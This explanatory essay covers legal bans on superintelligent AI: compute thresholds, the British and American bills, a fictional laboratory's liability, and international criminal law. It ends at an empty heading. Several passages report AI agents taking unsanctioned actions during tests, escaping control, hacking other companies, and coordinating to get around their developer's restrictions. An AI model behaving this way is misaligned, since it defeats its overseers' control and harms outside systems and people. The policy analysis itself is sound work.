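# Banning AI systems by what they can do, and enforcing the ban by detection and punishment

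## What it means to ban an ability and punish violations afterwards

A capability-based prohibition is a law that forbids AI systems above a certain level of ability, regardless of what went into building them or how their owners intend to use them. Bills in Britain and the United States would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work, including the design of further AI. States could enforce such a law as they enforce laws against fraud or burglary. Investigators would look for people who have broken it, courts would punish them, and the authorities would seize or destroy what they made.

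Laws against burglary rely on deterrence. Burglars still break into houses and the police never catch some of them, but the law works as long as the expectation of punishment keeps most people from trying. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear that a single violation could produce a system that its makers cannot control or switch off, after which there may be no courts left to punish anyone. Much of the dispute over these bans is about whether deterrence, which suits repeated, survivable crimes, can work for a crime that might happen only once.

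### What a law could take hold of

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. To train it, developers start with random numbers, run huge amounts of text through the model, and adjust the numbers slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming or mathematics, and the developers' software adjusts the weights to reinforce whatever led to good answers. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model, and the file can be copied like any other, so a law that promises to destroy what violators made has to account for copies.

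Engineers measure the computing power, or compute, used in training by counting elementary arithmetic operations. AI laws repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 useful operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

A legislature can regulate these ingredients, or it can regulate the result. A rule on compute, chips or research is an input limit. For rules on the result, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, distinguish three kinds of prohibition:

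- A capability prohibition concerns what a system can do, regardless of use. A law against building any system able to copy itself onto other computers unaided would be one, even if the system never did it.
- A use prohibition concerns a particular application, regardless of how capable the system is. The European Union's AI Act has several, among them restrictions on identifying people remotely by their faces or bodies in real time.
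- An outcome prohibition concerns a harmful result, regardless of design or intent. A law that held a developer responsible whenever its system caused a death would be an example.

Schwab and colleagues point out that a capability ban implies enforcement by testing systems in advance, a use ban by policing conduct, and an outcome ban by incident reports and liability after something has gone wrong. A ban on superintelligence is a capability ban, so developers would violate it by building a superintelligent system.

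### Why not just limit compute?

Compute appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate it before a training run begins, whereas nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not exist yet. Existing laws use it to trigger duties rather than to cap training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26.

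The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, which means that it halved every 16 months. More recent estimates are a good deal higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

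C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much added compute increases capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The researchers got an average k of 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The exponential of 0.297/0.168 is roughly 6, so the same capability needs about a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier.

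Over three years the factor is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A result that takes 10^26 operations today would then take about 4.6 × 10^23. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Efficiency gain per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 5.9 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues, central) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
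| 50-fold (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^20 |

In the middle row, a job that took ten thousand of the imaginary chips four months takes a hundred of them less than two, which presents inspectors with a different problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a detailed survey of how states might check one another's compliance, covers only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, partly so that smaller users can be left in peace. A run on a hundred chips falls outside that scope. The survey also warns that proving a model took fewer operations than a set limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger.

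The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because k is hard to estimate. Their equation also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale, which may not be true. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes innovations that help a lot in very large training runs and hardly at all in small ones. If much recent progress is like that, someone trying to evade a limit with a small cluster would gain less than the table implies.

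*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), however, includes internal training data from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, where Kaplan is chief science officer. According to *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Radar Digital's news report on the post, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress. The company's very strongest models may well have taken more, as a commenter noted in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Still, a statute that covered only models above 10^26 operations would have missed systems at or near the frontier this year, which makes the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range hard to believe.

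A legislature can lower the compute threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers, which it expects to bring more of its own models under regulation, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If algorithms improve six-fold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress. The legislature then has to cut again, and each cut brings more people under regulation. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, already objects that a 10^25 cutoff would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Another response is to slow the progress of algorithms. *Why a research ban?*, an online supplement to a book on superintelligence, proposes doing this by outlawing the publication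 of better ones.

Measuring something between compute and finished ability does not help much either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before the reinforcement-learning stage. Three successive Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's account of the post. The later stage of training had added ability that the loss did not measure. Kaplan's own proposal relies mainly on tests of the finished model's abilities.

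A capability ban does not erode in this way, because a law that forbids superintelligence applies whether training took 10^27 operations or 10^22. But the legislature gives up the convenience of a number known in advance, since an ability can be observed only in a system that somebody has already at least partly trained. When the state acts therefore becomes much more important.

### Before, during and after

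The state can require permission before an activity starts, intervene while it is under way, or punish a breach afterwards. Explosives law does all three. A quarry needs a licence to store dynamite, an inspector can close an unsafe store, and prosecutors can charge someone over a fatal blast. For AI, requiring permission means that a developer must satisfy an authority before starting a training run. Intervention means that someone watches the run and can stop it. Punishment afterwards lets developers start without asking anyone, but penalises them if they break the ban.

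Many legal systems also make it a crime to possess explosives with intent to endanger life. This is a preparatory offence, meaning a crime that a person completes by attempting, planning or risking a harm, before the harm occurs. Enforcing such a law is a form of punishment, since somebody has already done the forbidden thing and the police need evidence of it, but it can also work as an intervention, because an arrest may stop the project.

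Suppose a company starts a run meant to produce superintelligence and the result falls short. If the statute forbids only the finished system, the company has committed no crime and may try again, but if it also forbids the attempt, the company broke the law on the first day. A legislature could also cover recklessness, which means going ahead despite a serious risk that a reasonable person would not have taken. It could also forbid a precursor capability, a lesser and more measurable ability that signals the forbidden one is near. Each of these moves the offence earlier, which makes it more likely that a court can act before the forbidden system exists. But none of them provides a way to detect the run, and if nobody notices it, even a ban on preparation will be enforced too late.

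Schwab and colleagues describe capability bans as the kind that authorities can enforce before harm occurs, because a capability "can be tested before release". That seems right for most dangerous abilities. Testing before release offers less reassurance for superintelligence, because the developer must build the system before anyone can test it, and testing carries its own risks. Schwab and colleagues mention that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two leading developers published accounts of AI agents, well short of superintelligence, taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

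### What the law forbids now

The best picture of existing bans comes from the same study by Schwab and colleagues. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, regulatory guidance, national strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions that matter in AI regulation but host no frontier developer, among them the European Union, Britain, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. They worked from primary texts, with AI helping to do much of the extraction, and kept only instruments that concern general-purpose AI or the risks specific to it. They coded each provision by what it covers, how strict it is, and whether it specifies a way to detect breaches. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The study excludes defence and national security, as well as the United States and China, the two countries where a ban on superintelligence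 would matter most.

Within those limits, the researchers found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and 19 of the 24 capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. None of the 127 defines a level of capability at which it takes effect, which a ban on superintelligence would need to do. The counts should be treated with some caution because the researchers made one record per section of a document, so a long ethics guideline can count for more than a short criminal statute.

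The closest thing to a precedent is a group of provisions from four jurisdictions on loss of control, meaning AI that people cannot reliably correct or shut down. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive humans. The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework that limits self-replication and requires real-time kill switches. Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories not to proceed in certain circumstances. These provisions share no threshold or trigger, so they offer no established definition for a drafter to borrow.

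The results on detection are worse. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not specify who would detect a breach. Those that do provide for detection usually leave the regulated party to monitor itself. Only about eight of the 127 identify an outside monitor, based on the percentages Schwab and colleagues report. Absolute prohibitions do worst, with 27 of the 39 specifying no means of detection. According to the researchers, this is because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation, while conditional bans mostly belong to administrative regimes that already have a supervisor.

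This finding is limited because the study records what the texts provide for, not what police or regulators do in practice. Criminal statutes rarely specify how anyone will discover the crime, and nobody considers murder law weak for that reason. But a training run in a private data centre is harder to discover than a murder, which leaves a body and usually someone who reports a person missing. Most of the people who know what the training run is for work for the company running it.

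## The case for a criminal ban on building superintelligence

In September 2026 lawmakers in London and Washington introduced bills that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Each bill describes the forbidden system and names an authority that would look for violators. Hardly any of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected do both. The British bill carries a maximum sentence of life in prison and the American one 20 years.

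The argument for these bills begins with the point that a ban on an ability, unlike a compute limit, stays effective as chips and algorithms improve. This supports a ban but doesn't by itself justify prison sentences, because a regulator could enforce the same ban by fining companies or closing them down. The reasons for using criminal law have more to do with who would break the ban.

A company that expects superintelligence to make it the richest firm in history might pay almost any fine, and the money would come from its shareholders. A prison sentence would personally punish the executives who decide whether to start a large training run. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British bill, therefore requires judges to consider at sentencing whether an offender had executive authority over the project.

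The law would also have few people to deter. Training a leading model takes specialists, a data centre and a great deal of money. Most of the senior specialists work for well-known companies or put their names on papers, so police could watch them more easily than potential burglars. These specialists can easily find other well-paid work, so they would give up little by obeying.

This argument gets weaker over time, for the same reason that compute limits do. As training gets cheaper, people outside the big laboratories will eventually be able to do what only those laboratories can do now. Supporters can reply that the big laboratories will be the first to be able to build superintelligence, so a law that deters them prevents the most likely disaster and gains time to deal with everyone else. That is a decent reply, but supporters who make it concede that the ban alone might work only for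 a while.

Criminal law also marks an act as wrong. A researcher who refuses to work on superintelligence today has to persuade colleagues that the danger is real. If the work were a crime, the researcher could refuse because it was illegal, and so could the bank that finances the project and the firm that rents out the chips. Some people in the industry would apparently welcome this. Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the American bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees volunteered their support, and their colleagues may disagree.

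Finally, a law could hold companies to their own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office announcing the American bill, cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause development if their technology outgrows their safeguards. The bill's sponsors accuse all three of racing ahead regardless. A company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, so each has a reason to keep going even if all would prefer to stop. A criminal law would stop them together, at least within one country.

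### The British draft

In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the House of Commons, Labour MP Alex Sobel worked with ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, on an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

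ControlAI also drafted a complete statute, dated May. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reported that Sobel introduced the bill in the Commons on 8 September as a private member's bill, which an individual MP brings without the government. The text before Parliament may differ in places from the May draft.

Section 7 of ControlAI's draft creates two of its four main offences, both about development. A person commits the first by intentionally doing something designed to develop superintelligence or to make its development easier. The section counts two kinds of work as making it easier: trying to improve a model at one of several dangerous skills, and automating AI research. On a plain reading, a team that set out to make a model better at hacking would be guilty even if everyone on the team thought superintelligence was impossible. The offence is preparatory because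 it doesn't require anyone to succeed.

The second offence in section 7 is recklessness. The prosecution must show a substantial risk that the defendant's activities could develop superintelligence or help someone develop it. It must also show that the defendant either failed to consider that risk properly or went ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have done so. This test is stricter for a leading laboratory than for a student, because the laboratory knows more about what its methods tend to produce.

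Section 9 forbids deploying or operating a superintelligent system, and section 14 forbids automated AI research, broadly meaning work to let AI systems develop AI without a person approving each important stage beforehand. Both apply only to people who act intentionally. The draft also backs these offences with lesser ones:

| Section | What it forbids | State of mind | Maximum for an individual | Maximum for a company |
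|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7(1)(a) | Activities designed to develop superintelligence or help develop it | Intention | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| 7(1)(b) | Activities that risk doing so | Reckless disregard | Life in prison | The same |
| 9 | Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | Life in prison | The same |
| 14 | Automated AI research | Intention | Life in prison | The same |
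| 13(9) | Neglecting precautions that ministers prescribe | No reasonable excuse | A fine that ministers set | A fine that ministers set |
| 19 | Falsifying or hiding information that the law requires | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both | A fine |

Under this draft, someone charged with intentional development cannot cite intended benefits of any kind as a defence. Nor can they argue that they followed a voluntary safety code or that the forbidden work was a sideline to other research. A regulator weighing harms against benefits might let a laboratory continue because its model could find new medicines, but a jury would have to convict even if it heard about the medicines.

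The rules for recklessness are a little more lenient, because the court must consider any extra precautions the defendant took, except those for managing the dangers of superintelligence once it exists. A laboratory would get credit for trying to prevent a superintelligent system from emerging, but not for spending heavily on ways to control one. This differs sharply from how AI companies usually describe safety, and it follows from the bill's premise that nobody should be building superintelligence.

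The company penalties depend heavily on turnover. A company with sales of £10 billion a year would face a fine of up to £1 billion. If the offence continued, the court could add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which would be about £1.4 million a day, or £500 million over a full year. For a company with sales below £180 million, the maximum would be the £18 million figure. That is a modest sum for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything, and the threat to its staff would probably matter more than the fine. Courts would also have to order the forfeiture of the model and the equipment.

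Section 22 extends that threat to many people. If a company commits an offence, the law would treat anyone who was wholly or partly responsible for it, or who took part in activities that contributed to it, as having committed it too. To avoid liability, an individual would have to show all three of these things: that they did not intend to take part in anything that might contribute to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected something, complained to a manager and then carried on working would fail the second test. Judges would consider the engineer's role in sentencing, so a life term is hard to imagine, but the engineer would still have a conviction.

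Some of the draft's cross-references are wrong. The clause that sets the fine for neglecting precautions cites section 13(7), which covers how often ministers must review their own risk assessment, but the offence is in section 13(9). The clause on automated research cites a subsection that does not exist. Parliament's lawyers could fix these errors quickly, and they would have to, because courts are reluctant to punish anyone under a penalty clause that cites the wrong provision.

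### One laboratory, stage by stage

Larkfield, an invented laboratory in London, is training a model to write software. Ministers have already issued the precautions that the draft calls for, and Larkfield follows them. It filters hacking manuals out of the training data and avoids rewarding the model for breaking into anything. Two months in, a routine test shows that the model can get into a simulated bank's network without help, which the previous version could not do. Cyberattack is one of four abilities that the draft lists as signs of approaching superintelligence.

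At this point Larkfield has probably committed no crime. Nobody designed the run to improve hacking, so the development was not intentional. Recklessness is harder to rule out, because the draft presumes a substantial risk once such an improvement has happened. The case would then depend on whether a reasonable laboratory, knowing what Larkfield knew, would have gone ahead. Larkfield has a good argument that one would have, because it took the required precautions and had no warning. A prosecutor might reply that everyone in the field knows that models which get better at programming tend to get better at hacking. For this reason, the draft requires ministers to write precautions for skills that carry over in this way, and Larkfield's best defence is that it followed those too.

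Suppose an engineer skipped the data filter to save a week. Without a reasonable excuse, that is an offence under section 13, punishable by a fine. But if the missing filter was materially connected to the risk, a court could also treat the omission as enough to show recklessness under section 7, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors could therefore bring a charge that carries a fine or one that carries life in prison for the same shortcut.

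Larkfield's managers now read the test results. If they stop the run and report what happened, they could benefit from a self-reporting scheme that ministers would have to create for accidents, provided the company had taken the prescribed measures. If they carry on, their position becomes much worse, because the court must consider whether a defendant ignored test results or other warnings. The law would also count each day the company continues the work as a new offence, which allows the daily fines.

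A month later the sales team finds that security firms would pay a lot for a model that finds holes in their customers' networks before criminals do. Larkfield starts a new stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises breaking into thousands of simulated networks. This is intentional development under section 7, because the company is now trying to improve one of the listed skills. Its customers' good intentions are no defence, and neither is compliance with an industry code. The draft's prohibitions also bind the Crown, so a government agency that trained the same kind of model to protect hospitals would be breaking the same law. Whether that result is sensible depends on how closely one thinks hacking ability is tied to superintelligence, and a legislature could reasonably want an exception.

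Next, the head of research lets the model choose and run its own experiments and rewrite its training methods, reading only a summary on Fridays. Section 14 now applies. Larkfield would not breach it if a person approved each important stage before it began, however much of the work the model did in between. The offence concerns how the research is run, so prosecutors would not have to prove that it produced anything dangerous.

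Then Larkfield sells the model. Section 9 forbids deploying only superintelligence, and a model that hacks well is almost certainly not superintelligent by the draft's definition. The draft doesn't make it an offence to sell a system with one of the listed skills, although a minister could order Larkfield to withdraw it. The company therefore risks heavier punishment for training the model than for selling it to thousands of customers.

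If later versions did become superintelligent, section 9 would then apply. But it might be of little use by that point, because the draft defines superintelligence partly by its ability to defeat the police, the armed forces and the government, and a system with that ability could also stop a prosecution. Only the earlier offences, against deliberate training, recklessness and automated research, could realistically help.

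### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, first proposed limiting an input to AI. In March 2026 he announced a proposed moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, calling for "serious public debate and democratic oversight" of the technology (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) is dated 25 March. By 3 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, were proposing to outlaw superintelligence itself. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to do so.

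The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to cases from the intervening summer in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked into other companies' computers. In July, it adds, the public learned that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages while working together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This supports the sponsors' claim that companies are losing control of their systems, but the delay also gives some reason to doubt that outside investigators would notice sooner.

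Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September. The bill permanently bans developing or deploying superintelligence. It also bans developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research, and it covers systems that a company uses only internally. As in the British draft, recklessness is enough for a conviction. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) gives a hostile reading of the bill's wording.

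The bill combines regulation with criminal penalties. It would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, and pause work on advanced AI until the department had its staff and rules in place. "Advanced" means trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). The pause is therefore an input limit, with all the problems of one. After the pause, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter from the department. They would submit plans before starting development and obtain final approval before releasing anything to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is closer to how governments regulate nuclear power plants than to how they deal with burglary. The criminal penalties are for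 people who ignore the system or try to get around it.

Those penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and forced dissolution for companies, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Dissolution would punish even a laboratory with no customers, which a fine based on turnover would barely affect. But a court can adjust a fine to fit the offence, whereas dissolving a company such as Google would end many activities unrelated to superintelligence, so prosecutors or judges might hesitate to do it.

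*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, describes 20 years in prison as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years and possibly life. Twenty years is the maximum for a related crime, helping with the weapons programme of a terrorist group or of a state that sponsors terrorism. The bill is therefore lenient if its sponsors think superintelligence is as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

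The analogy with nuclear law works better for what the law forbids than for how it is enforced. Nuclear law punishes people for making or having a bomb, even if they never use it and whatever their intentions. Supporters want the same for superintelligence because, as with a bomb, a single use could be one too many. But a bomb-maker needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and governments have spent decades guarding and counting both. Prison sentences are a small part of what keeps nuclear weapons out of private hands. An AI developer needs chips, which are far more common and have many legal uses, so an AI law would have to rely more on criminal penalties.

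Larkfield would be in legal trouble sooner in California. One of the six traits is the ability to get past restrictions and hack into computers, so a model that could break into the simulated bank might well be illegal as soon as it gained that ability. Larkfield could argue that the improvement was an accident and that it had not been reckless, but the bill also covers possession, and after the test the company would know what the model could do. It would have to remove the ability or get rid of the model, perhaps with help from the new department, whose duties include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Investors who kept funding the project would also be at risk. The British draft has no offence of possession, so Larkfield's London managers could stop training and keep the model while they decided what to do.

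The American offence is so broad that it may already cover existing products. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release in September said current models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. If that is accurate, the leading laboratories would be breaking the law the day it took effect. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to halt those laboratories' most advanced work immediately. But that pause would end once the department had its rules, while the ban on the six traits appears to have no end date. Casar probably doesn't want to ban today's models permanently, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

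### Where the bills stand, and why start at home

Neither bill is likely to pass in its present form. Cappelletti gives the American one "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Roll Call reported that even the Alliance for Secure AI, which takes the danger seriously, did not endorse the ban. It praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The American bill will lapse if the present Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

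Casar is already planning a narrower bill. In November he called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. The day before, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. According to Reason, Casar thinks a "skinny bill" on this subject might attract some Republicans. It would resemble section 14 of the British draft without most of the other sections. A narrower ban would cover fewer existing products, but it would also not apply to a laboratory that reached superintelligence with human researchers in charge.

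The British bill is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. Parliament set its second reading, the first debate on a bill's general principles, for Friday 13 November. The Commons often has time for only one or two such bills on a Friday. If it does not reach a bill, a single MP can block it by calling out an objection, so the British bill may not be debated that day. Figueiredo reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the government had said it would not support the bill.

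Sobel appears to have expected that. He argues in PoliticsHome that the effort will force ministers to confront the danger, and that Britain should put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He says he is one of more than 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Supporting binding rules is a weaker commitment than supporting life sentences, so the figure does not show how many would vote for this bill.

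One objection to a national ban is that somebody else will build superintelligence instead. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. ControlAI's draft law would make a domestic ban a step towards such an agreement by requiring the government to seek a worldwide prohibition and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year to discuss the risks. The American bill similarly directs the government to pursue international agreements and to use export controls. A government that had outlawed superintelligence at home could argue for a worldwide ban without appearing to want a head start, and it would already have the criminal law that a treaty would presumably require.

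A British ban would have some effect even without a treaty, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But the draft does not apply to activities wholly outside the United Kingdom, so Larkfield could escape it by moving the whole project and its staff abroad.

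## The case for enforcement across borders

Larkfield could not escape the British draft by renting computers abroad. Under section 38 of ControlAI's draft, an activity counts as British if a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work happens in the United Kingdom. Managers in London who approved every stage of a training run in Norway would probably still be breaking the law, and so would an executive in California who directed a team in London. A court could look at who approved the money and who had the power to cancel the project. Larkfield would be outside the law only if it moved all its computers, managers and staff abroad.

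Parliament could close part of this gap by applying the ban to British citizens abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its members to punish their own nationals for offences anywhere in the world, as Meselson and Robinson explain in *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004). A similar clause would discourage Larkfield's British engineers from going with the project, at least if they wanted to return to Britain. The company could still hire people of other nationalities, which is why some supporters of a ban want to make building superintelligence an international crime.

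### What the crime would be

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects artificial superintelligence (ASI) to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, has drafted a treaty that would outlaw ASI and restrict chips and research. Article IX leaves punishment to the member states, each of which would pass the laws a domestic agency needs to penalise forbidden research. A note to the draft suggests that members might also extend the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth".

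The note is a single sentence, and it is ambiguous on the most important point, which is what a prosecutor would have to prove. The prosecutor might need to show only that the researcher was deliberately building superintelligence, or also that the researcher was willing to sacrifice everyone else. Most AI developers would sincerely deny being willing to do that.

*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of "omnicide", the intentional destruction of humanity, as distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. It calls for a separate convention because new technologies could let many governments and private groups cause human extinction on their own. Because the crime requires intent, it would cover a doomsday cult that built an AI to kill everyone, but not a company that expected its AI to cure cancer and caused extinction by accident. The sponsors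 of the British and American bills are mainly worried about companies like that.

In *Endangering Humanity*, McKinnon (2017) proposes a crime of "postericide", which a person would commit through intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". The crime wouldn't require any deaths. McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where the prosecution must prove that the driver had too much alcohol in the blood, but not that the journey would have ended in a crash. Legislators have already judged the danger by looking at how often drunk drivers kill people.

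The comparison also shows a difficulty with prosecuting postericide, which is that there are no statistics on how often superintelligence causes extinction. McKinnon argues that society can ignore the exact probability of a disaster if it meets three conditions, which she takes from the philosopher Henry Shue. The possible loss must be massive, the costs of prevention must not be excessive, and the disaster must be likely enough, in the sense that people understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up. Her main examples concern the climate, and she thinks there is far less evidence or reliable theory for technological dangers, among which she lists AI. Someone who accepts the argument for a ban will still think that superintelligence meets all three conditions, but a defendant could call expert witnesses to say that nobody understands the mechanism, and the court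 would then have to judge the theory of AI risk itself.

A much older proposal avoids this. In 1996 the Harvard Sussex Program, which studied chemical and biological weapons, started work on a convention that would make involvement with them a crime under international law. The resulting text, *Draft Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime*, by Crawford, Dugard and colleagues, would make it an offence to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or keep such a weapon, to build a factory for one, or to order, assist or attempt any of these. Prosecutors would not need to prove that the weapon endangered humanity, because the states that wrote the earlier treaties had already decided that such weapons should not exist. Government scientists could not plead that they were following orders, although a defendant who reasonably believed the work was lawful would have a defence.

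A ban on superintelligence could copy most of this, but not the definition of the weapon. The draft defines biological weapons by purpose, counting germs as weapons if their type and quantity have no justification for medical, protective or other peaceful uses. This lets vaccine laboratories keep working. But every AI company would claim a peaceful purpose too, so a convention on superintelligence would have to make purpose irrelevant, as the British draft does, and define the forbidden system by its abilities alone.

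| Proposal | What it would punish | What the defendant must intend or know | Would it cover a company that expects its superintelligence to be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note to MIRI's treaty | Developing superintelligence at humanity's expense | Deliberate development, and possibly willingness to harm | Unclear |
| Omnicide | Destroying humanity | The destruction itself | No |
| Postericide | Conduct fit to bring humanity close to extinction | Intention or recklessness | Yes, if the court finds the company's staff reckless |
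| Harvard Sussex model, with purpose made irrelevant | Developing the forbidden system | Knowledge of what they are developing | Yes |

### How a case reaches the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for the worst international crimes, including crimes against humanity. Its powers come from the Rome Statute, a treaty adopted in 1998 and in force since 2002. The court publishes the text with its amendments (International Criminal Court, 2021).

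The Court can try only the crimes listed in the Statute: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Judges may not extend a definition by analogy, and they must read ambiguous wording in the defendant's favour.

The crime must also have taken place on the territory of a state that accepts the Court's authority, or the accused must be a national of such a state. Britain is a member, so if building superintelligence were on the Court's list of crimes and Britain had accepted the addition, Larkfield's British staff would still be within the Court's jurisdiction after moving abroad. The United Nations Security Council can refer a situation to the Court without this link to a member state. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a referral, and the first two are home to most of the leading AI developers.

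A member state or the Security Council can then start the case by referring a situation to the prosecutor. The prosecutor can also open an investigation without a referral if a panel of judges permits it. The Council can suspend any investigation or prosecution for twelve months at a time.

National courts go first. The prosecutor must notify all the member states, and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction, and each has a month to reply that it is already investigating. If one asks to take over, the prosecutor has to stand aside unless the judges decide otherwise, and can normally reconsider after six months. The Court can step back in if the national investigation is a sham or if the state's legal system has collapsed. This procedure is sensible for a massacre that has already happened, but a large training run might take only four months, so it could finish before the prosecutor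 can reconsider. Judges can let the prosecutor preserve evidence in the meantime, but that would not stop the run.

The prosecution normally has to prove intent and knowledge, which means showing that the defendant meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Recklessness is not enough. Public office does not protect even a head of state. The Court has no jurisdiction over companies, so it could imprison Larkfield's chief executive but could not fine or dissolve Larkfield.

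### Whether building superintelligence is already an international crime

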